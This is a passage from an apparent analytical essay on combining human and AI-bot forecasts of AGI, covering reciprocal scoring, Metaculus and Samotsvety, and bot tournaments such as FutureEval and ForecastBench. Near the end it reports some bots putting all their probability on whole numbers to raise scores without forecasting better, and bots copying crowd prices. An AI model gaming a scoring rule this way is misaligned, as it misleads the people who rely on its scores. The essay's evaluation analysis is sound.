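| Overall | 40% | 39% | 27% |

The law lowers the chance of AGI whether progress is fast or slow. But the correct conditional forecast is higher with the law than without it, because the law mostly passes when progress is fast. An official who read only the bottom row would conclude that licensing speeds up AGI. The operator can reduce this problem by also conditioning on the pace of progress, but each extra condition divides the forecasters' attention further.

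Metaculus also has questions about the world five years after AGI, but far fewer people forecast on them than on the questions about when AGI will arrive. In mid-2026, the question about the US employment rate five years after AGI had 28 forecasters and a median of 39.7%. The question about whether humans would be extinct by then had 168 forecasters and an aggregate of 1%. Nobody will collect a score if humans are extinct, so a forecaster who cares only about points does best by forecasting as close to 0% as the site allows. Sempere notes a similar problem with questions about unimaginable wealth, since a prize is worth less to people who are already rich.

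### Paying for agreement

Reciprocal scoring pays people to predict another group's forecasts, so they can be scored before the outcome is known. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on questions with known answers. It randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. So forecasters paid for agreement seem to work as hard at being right as those paid for accuracy, at least when they can expect the reference group to be well informed.

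Paying forecasters for how close they come to a reference group's median can discourage them from reporting their own beliefs about AGI. Suppose you think AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035, and you know that the group's median is 20%. If your payment falls with the squared distance between your forecast and that median, you lose 0.16 by reporting 60% and nothing by reporting 20%. Like selecting forecasters by agreement, this method preserves any shared bias, and it pays the people who could correct that bias to report the median instead of what they believe.

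The choice of reference group can affect a forecast more than anything the forecasters know. In late 2022, the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave about a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. Hadshar compares this with Samotsvety's 31% for AGI by the same year. The criteria differ, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two forecasts, but both groups had members with excellent records. A forecaster paid to match one of these groups would have answered 1% or 31%, depending on the group.

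### A small team or the open crowd

Lifland argued in 2022 that Metaculus's AI forecasts deserve little weight. He wrote that the site rewarded people for making shallow forecasts on many questions and that anyone could join. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading one long report on AI risk, while most Samotsvety members had at least skimmed that report. He ranked Samotsvety's aggregate forecasts above those of superforecasters, and below only those of individuals with great judgment who had spent a very long time on the subject. Sempere adds that platforms pay forecasters badly or not at all, so most treat forecasting as a hobby and do little research.

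Both helped found the group they favour, and Lifland admits he may be biased. But the complaint is plausible. A person can form a decent view of an election from polls in ten minutes, whereas a view on AGI depends on arguments about computing power, investment and the limits of current methods that take days to work through.

The case against the small team is that its members resemble one another. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says that Samotsvety's forecasters were selected for interest in AI, and that some joined through social connections. Lifland checked for this in 2022 by separating out the forecasts of the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, before they joined the team. These five put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 14%, compared with 25% for all eleven members. The gap was smaller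 for AGI within 20 years, at 26% compared with 32%. Five people are too few to settle anything, but leaving out the members from one community nearly halves the takeover estimate, which means the group is not averaging independent views.

Choosing between Metaculus and Samotsvety made little difference to the predicted AGI date at the time. Epoch AI's review lists Metaculus's probability of AGI as 29% by 2030 and 63% by 2050 in October 2022, with 314 forecasters, and Samotsvety's as 28% and 60% a few months later. Epoch AI's staff gave Samotsvety the most weight of the five judgment-based forecasts they compared, 0.40 against 0.23 for Metaculus, but swapping the two weights would have barely changed the result. The forecasts may have agreed because the extra research added little, or because both crowds were reading the same arguments.

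FutureSearch, a forecasting company, prefers to follow a few named researchers who have good records and keep revising their predicted dates. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026. Following these researchers is a good way to learn which news matters, because they explain their revisions. Relying on them to choose a date is riskier, because a few people who talk to one another can easily share an error.

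An operator of an open platform can use both a large crowd and a well-read group. If only one in twenty of the 1,900 people on Metaculus's general AI question has studied the subject seriously, there are 95 such people, many more than Samotsvety's eight, but a plain median gives them hardly any influence. The operator could ask everyone how many hours they have spent on the question and which main arguments they have read, then publish the well-read group's median beside the median of everyone. People may exaggerate their reading if it gives them more influence, so a short quiz on the resolution criteria would be a useful check. If the two medians agree, the complaint about shallow research matters less. If they are ten years apart, readers should see both dates, because there is no track record yet for judging which is more credible.

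## Adding AI systems to the pool of forecasters

Many technical AI questions attract too few people for an operator to select among them. A bot, an AI system that submits forecasts automatically, will answer every question at low cost. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research on bots, reports that the 15 most successful prize winners in a fall 2025 survey spent about $1.40 per question. Ten such bots would cost about $14 per question, plus the work of building them, compared with $2,000 for the experts in the earlier example. Bots also answer hundreds of questions in a few months, so an operator can test selection more easily with them than with people.

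### A tournament that selects its team

Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which bots compete with one another and the best also compete against Pro Forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed for $50,000. Metaculus ran about 65 of them itself, mostly to compare language models using the same prompt. It asked 327 questions on subjects from elections to AI, annulled 30 and scored the other 297.

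To form a team, Metaculus ranked the bots by their total peer score on 198 of these questions and took the top ten. On yes/no questions, the team's forecast was its members' median forecast. Ten Pros answered the other 99 questions, which Metaculus had drawn at random from each week's list. The Pros had three days per question and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

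Using separate questions makes this a clean test of selection. The table shows how the selected teams have done against the Pros. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and I calculated its interval from the reported significance level.

| Season | Bot team's score per question against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
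| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to +6 |

On a yes/no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is four times its standard error, so the bots almost certainly caught up. The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from a tie, but the teams may not be equally good, since the summer data are compatible with a six-point lead for either side.

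Individually, the best people were still ahead of the best bots. Professional forecasters took nine of the top ten places in a combined ranking in spring and six in summer.

The selection worked well, since six of the ten bots that Metaculus chose in spring were also among the ten best bots on the 99 questions it had not used to choose them. A random selection would have included fewer than one of those ten on average. Both rankings used total scores, so some of the overlap comes from bots that answered nearly every question. The order within the top ten meant little, because their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 and the typical confidence interval was 8.5 points wide.

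### How many bots to keep

In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Performance declined beyond about ten bots and levelled off at around 50 bots. The team of four had the highest estimated score, but the differences among small teams were too noisy to be meaningful.

In the summer results, the team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the top ten, scoring −12.08 compared with −0.26. The full team was about as far behind the Pros as the selected team had been in 2024.

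Among people on Metaculus, by contrast, small groups of the best forecasters never clearly beat the whole crowd. One likely reason for the difference is that the small human groups suffered because their members went weeks without updating, whereas all the bots answered each question within the same 90 minutes. Another is that the weaker bots resembled one another. Eleven of Metaculus's own bots in spring used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. Taking the median limits the effect of bad forecasts when they are a minority, but not when most forecasts are mediocre and have similar errors.

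An operator can also drop some weak bots before any question resolves. Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, and the version that spent more computation on reasoning before answering did better in all eight cases. Other signs are less certain. Among the bot makers who answered a survey, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast correlated with the score at 0.42, but none of the 33 features Metaculus tested was significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

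### Accurate bots that err differently

The best team isn't necessarily made up of the most accurate bots. If *p̄* is the average of several forecasts *p*ᵢ, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

(*p̄* − *y*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)².

The first term on the right is the members' average Brier score, and the second measures how much they disagree. A team improves if its members become more accurate or if they disagree more without becoming less accurate.

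Suppose a bot gave two events probabilities of 50% and 90%, and both happened. Its average Brier score is 0.130. The operator wants to add a second bot and average their forecasts.

| Second bot | Its forecasts | Its own score | Score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the first | 50% and 90% | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Slightly less accurate, with different errors | 85% and 50% | 0.136 | 0.098 |
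| Very inaccurate, with different errors | 10% and 50% | 0.530 | 0.290 |

The second option is the best one to combine with the first bot, even though it is slightly less accurate than the near-copy. The third option's forecasts differ from the first bot's as much as the second's do, but they are too inaccurate to help.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect on 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025. They used four leading models and a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained further on forecasting questions. They scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among these models, with no more than three from any one. The best combination took two forecasts from gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

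Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it averaged 1.7 points less per question on the Baseline score, which gives a perfect forecast 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that each could largely replace the other.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. An effect of 1.7 points per question adds up to about 190 points over 113 questions, and a team would lose 200 points by giving the actual outcome 5% instead of 20% on a single question. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for Mantic, a company that builds forecasting bots, also chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, and did not calculate confidence intervals. Their general conclusion is still plausible because it follows from the formula, and because the maker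 of the best open-source bot in the spring tournament had also included Grok because its errors were different.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found that no combination of language models, and no team of people and models, predicted the fundraising success of new businesses better than the best model alone. The study used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Models predicted which project in each possible pair would raise more, and their answers were used to rank all 30. The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual one. Rankings by the human evaluators, who included 346 managers and three trained investors, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45.

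Averaging can easily do worse than the best member if the others are much weaker, and this study mixed leading models with small open ones. But the comparison also favors the single model, because nobody knew it was the best until the results were known. With only 30 projects, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.74 is about 0.5 to 0.87, so another model might well lead next time. An operator would need evidence from earlier questions before relying on one model. In the spring tournament, where Metaculus chose beforehand, small teams scored about 2.5 points better than the top-ranked bot, though that difference could also be noise.

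### The claim of parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters instead of Pros. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from data series such as share prices, and the other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The overall score weights the two halves equally.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on the questions from platforms and markets. These questions are often about one-off events, so looking up a lot of data helps an AI less. The institute considers the results more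 consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the question, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, and that the superforecasters made them mostly alone and with little updating. Its superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. It adds that many of the questions are unlike those its clients ask.

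The objection is partly right. The benchmark adjusts for question difficulty, so the age of the forecasts is not a problem in itself, but the human sample is small. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters each forecast once, and that only 57 of their questions from platforms and markets had resolved by August 2026. Superforecasters would probably also do better today because they can use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%.

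In another way, the comparison favors people. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the study compares a single AI with the median of a group of superforecasters, who benefit from aggregation. This matters less for Cassi's system, which already combines several models.

Published ForecastBench scores are comparable only if they are from the same date. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from spring 2026, shows the superforecasters leading the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on questions from platforms and markets. In August they trailed Cassi's system by 75.6 to 76.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traces their 4.7-point drop to the way the benchmark rescales everyone's scores as the pool of questions becomes harder.

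The institute promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for fall 2026, but I found no results by early December. Until it publishes them, FutureEval is the better evidence on parity, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same week and the Pros can talk to one another. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier tournaments, in which the Pros led by a large margin, before Metaculus published the near-tie of spring 2026. But FutureEval's questions all resolve within months, so it can't show whether bots match people on longer-range forecasts.

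### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. In the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, people finished first and second and an AI finished third, though *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) notes that luck plays a large part. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, according to de Neufville, who works with Preseen, the company whose bot came third in spring. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second.

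A high rank in the Cup can be misleading, because most entrants answer only some of the questions. One of Metaculus's simple in-house bots finished 33rd of 1,130 in spring, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. The bot outranked more than a thousand people largely because it answered every question. De Neufville compares such contests to exhibition matches. An operator selecting bots should rely instead on FutureEval's larger set of questions.

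### Bots that copy the crowd

ForecastBench can also make bots look better at forecasting than they are, because it gives forecasters the price or crowd forecast from ten days before the deadline for each question from a platform or market. Dominus compared the benchmark's simple models with and without this information, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
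| Simple models that did not see the price | 51.5 |
| The same models after seeing the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied without changes | 70.9 |

Almost all of the models' apparent skill came from the price, and copying it exactly would have made them more accurate. Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they were given. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the price in a significance test without that correction. This is still reasonable evidence because other people had already singled them out.

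If an operator adds bots that mostly repeat the crowd's forecast, the aggregate will seem to combine many more forecasters without containing more information. A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that a bot copied it, since good forecasters often agree. The operator should collect the bots' forecasts before they can see the aggregate, and can then calculate each bot's contribution to it, as Budescu and Chen did for people. A bot that only copies will contribute close to nothing, however good its own score.

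Training bots to agree with the crowd doesn't seem to work either. Metaculus optimised a prompt to match the Community Prediction, but on live questions in fall 2025 the bot with that prompt averaged 2.76 points, compared with 4.71 for the same model with the ordinary prompt.

### Near-identical entries

Bots are so cheap to run that one person can enter dozens. Suppose 50 people forecast an AI milestone, and their probabilities are 21%, 22% and so on up to 70%, with a median of 45.5%. If someone then enters 50 copies of one bot, each forecasting 20%, the median of all 100 forecasts falls to 20.5%. If the platform counts the copies as a single forecaster, the median falls only to 45%.

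Bots from different makers can be near-copies too. In the spring survey, the ten highest-scoring respondents outside Metaculus all used GPT-5.2 or a later version in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. An operator should ask makers which models they use and check how closely their bots' forecasts have matched on past questions. It can then average the forecasts within each group of similar bots and count each average as one vote. A less strict option is to apply the discount that Metaculus uses for related questions, which would give 50 near-copies about 5.6 votes in total.

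Recency weighting causes a similar problem. Among 100 forecasters, ten bots that update every hour would nearly always have the newest forecasts, so they would have about 43% of the weight in the Community Prediction, whether or not they had learned anything. Bots should have a fixed share of the weight in an aggregate, however often they update.

Some bots also make mistakes that people rarely do. Bot makers report that some bots get units wrong, or treat an open question as already resolved and forecast near-certainty. Taking the median forecast limits the damage, as does keeping each bot's probabilities between, say, 3% and 97%. On numeric questions whose answer had to be a whole number, some bots have put all their probability on whole numbers. This raised their scores without making them any better at forecasting, and people using Metaculus's ordinary controls could not do the same.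 Metaculus now converts such questions to a format with a fixed list of possible answers.

I think Metaculus is still right to leave a large, unselected pool of bots out of the Community Prediction by default, but this is probably too cautious for a selected team. An operator could publish three forecasts: the people's median, the median of four to ten bots chosen by past score from different model families, and a mixture of the two with weights set in advance. The mixture may well be the most accurate. If two teams are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging their forecasts reduces the expected squared error by 20%. In spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the teams' errors differed. Metaculus did not report how a mixture would have scored.

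The operator should repeat the selection every season. Makers can change their bots during a tournament, so a bot's track record may partly reflect an older version. A bot that keeps the same model also tends to get worse as its training data ages.

### Bots on questions about AI

Neither FutureEval nor ForecastBench gives separate results for AI questions in these reports. Metaculus divides its spring scores by question type. The bot team scored −2.51 against the Pros on yes/no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric ones, all from small samples. ForecastBench groups its questions by whether they were generated from data series or taken from platforms and markets. So the evidence that selected bots match skilled people combines all subjects, as do most human forecasters' records.

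The spring tournament included questions about AI companies, such as whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before March 15, but forecasting a legal filing is quite different from forecasting what a company's models will be able to do in two years.

Bots may share people's errors on AI milestones. In its prompt for yes/no questions, Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible advice for most questions, since about two thirds of the yes/no questions in the spring tournament resolved No. But on AI benchmarks, superforecasters and experts have repeatedly expected too little change. A language model whose training data ends before the latest releases may also rely on outdated information about what AI can do, unless it finds newer information through search. Dozens of bots with the same prompt or similar models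 would probably all make the same error.

Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* tests a related skill. Entrants submitted code that predicts whether a given AI system answered a particular benchmark question correctly. The competition closed on November 30, and the organisers are now analysing the results. The predictions concern answers that existing systems have already given, so even a very good result would not show that a program can forecast the next system's score.

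Metaculus could directly compare its bots and Pros on AI questions by labelling the ones they share and combining the scores over several seasons. If scores on these questions vary as much as scores on all questions did in spring, detecting a five-point difference would take about 50 independent questions. At ten shared AI questions a season, that would take five seasons, or more if the questions are correlated. Metaculus could shorten this by giving the Pros more AI questions, preferably on regulation and adoption as well as benchmarks.
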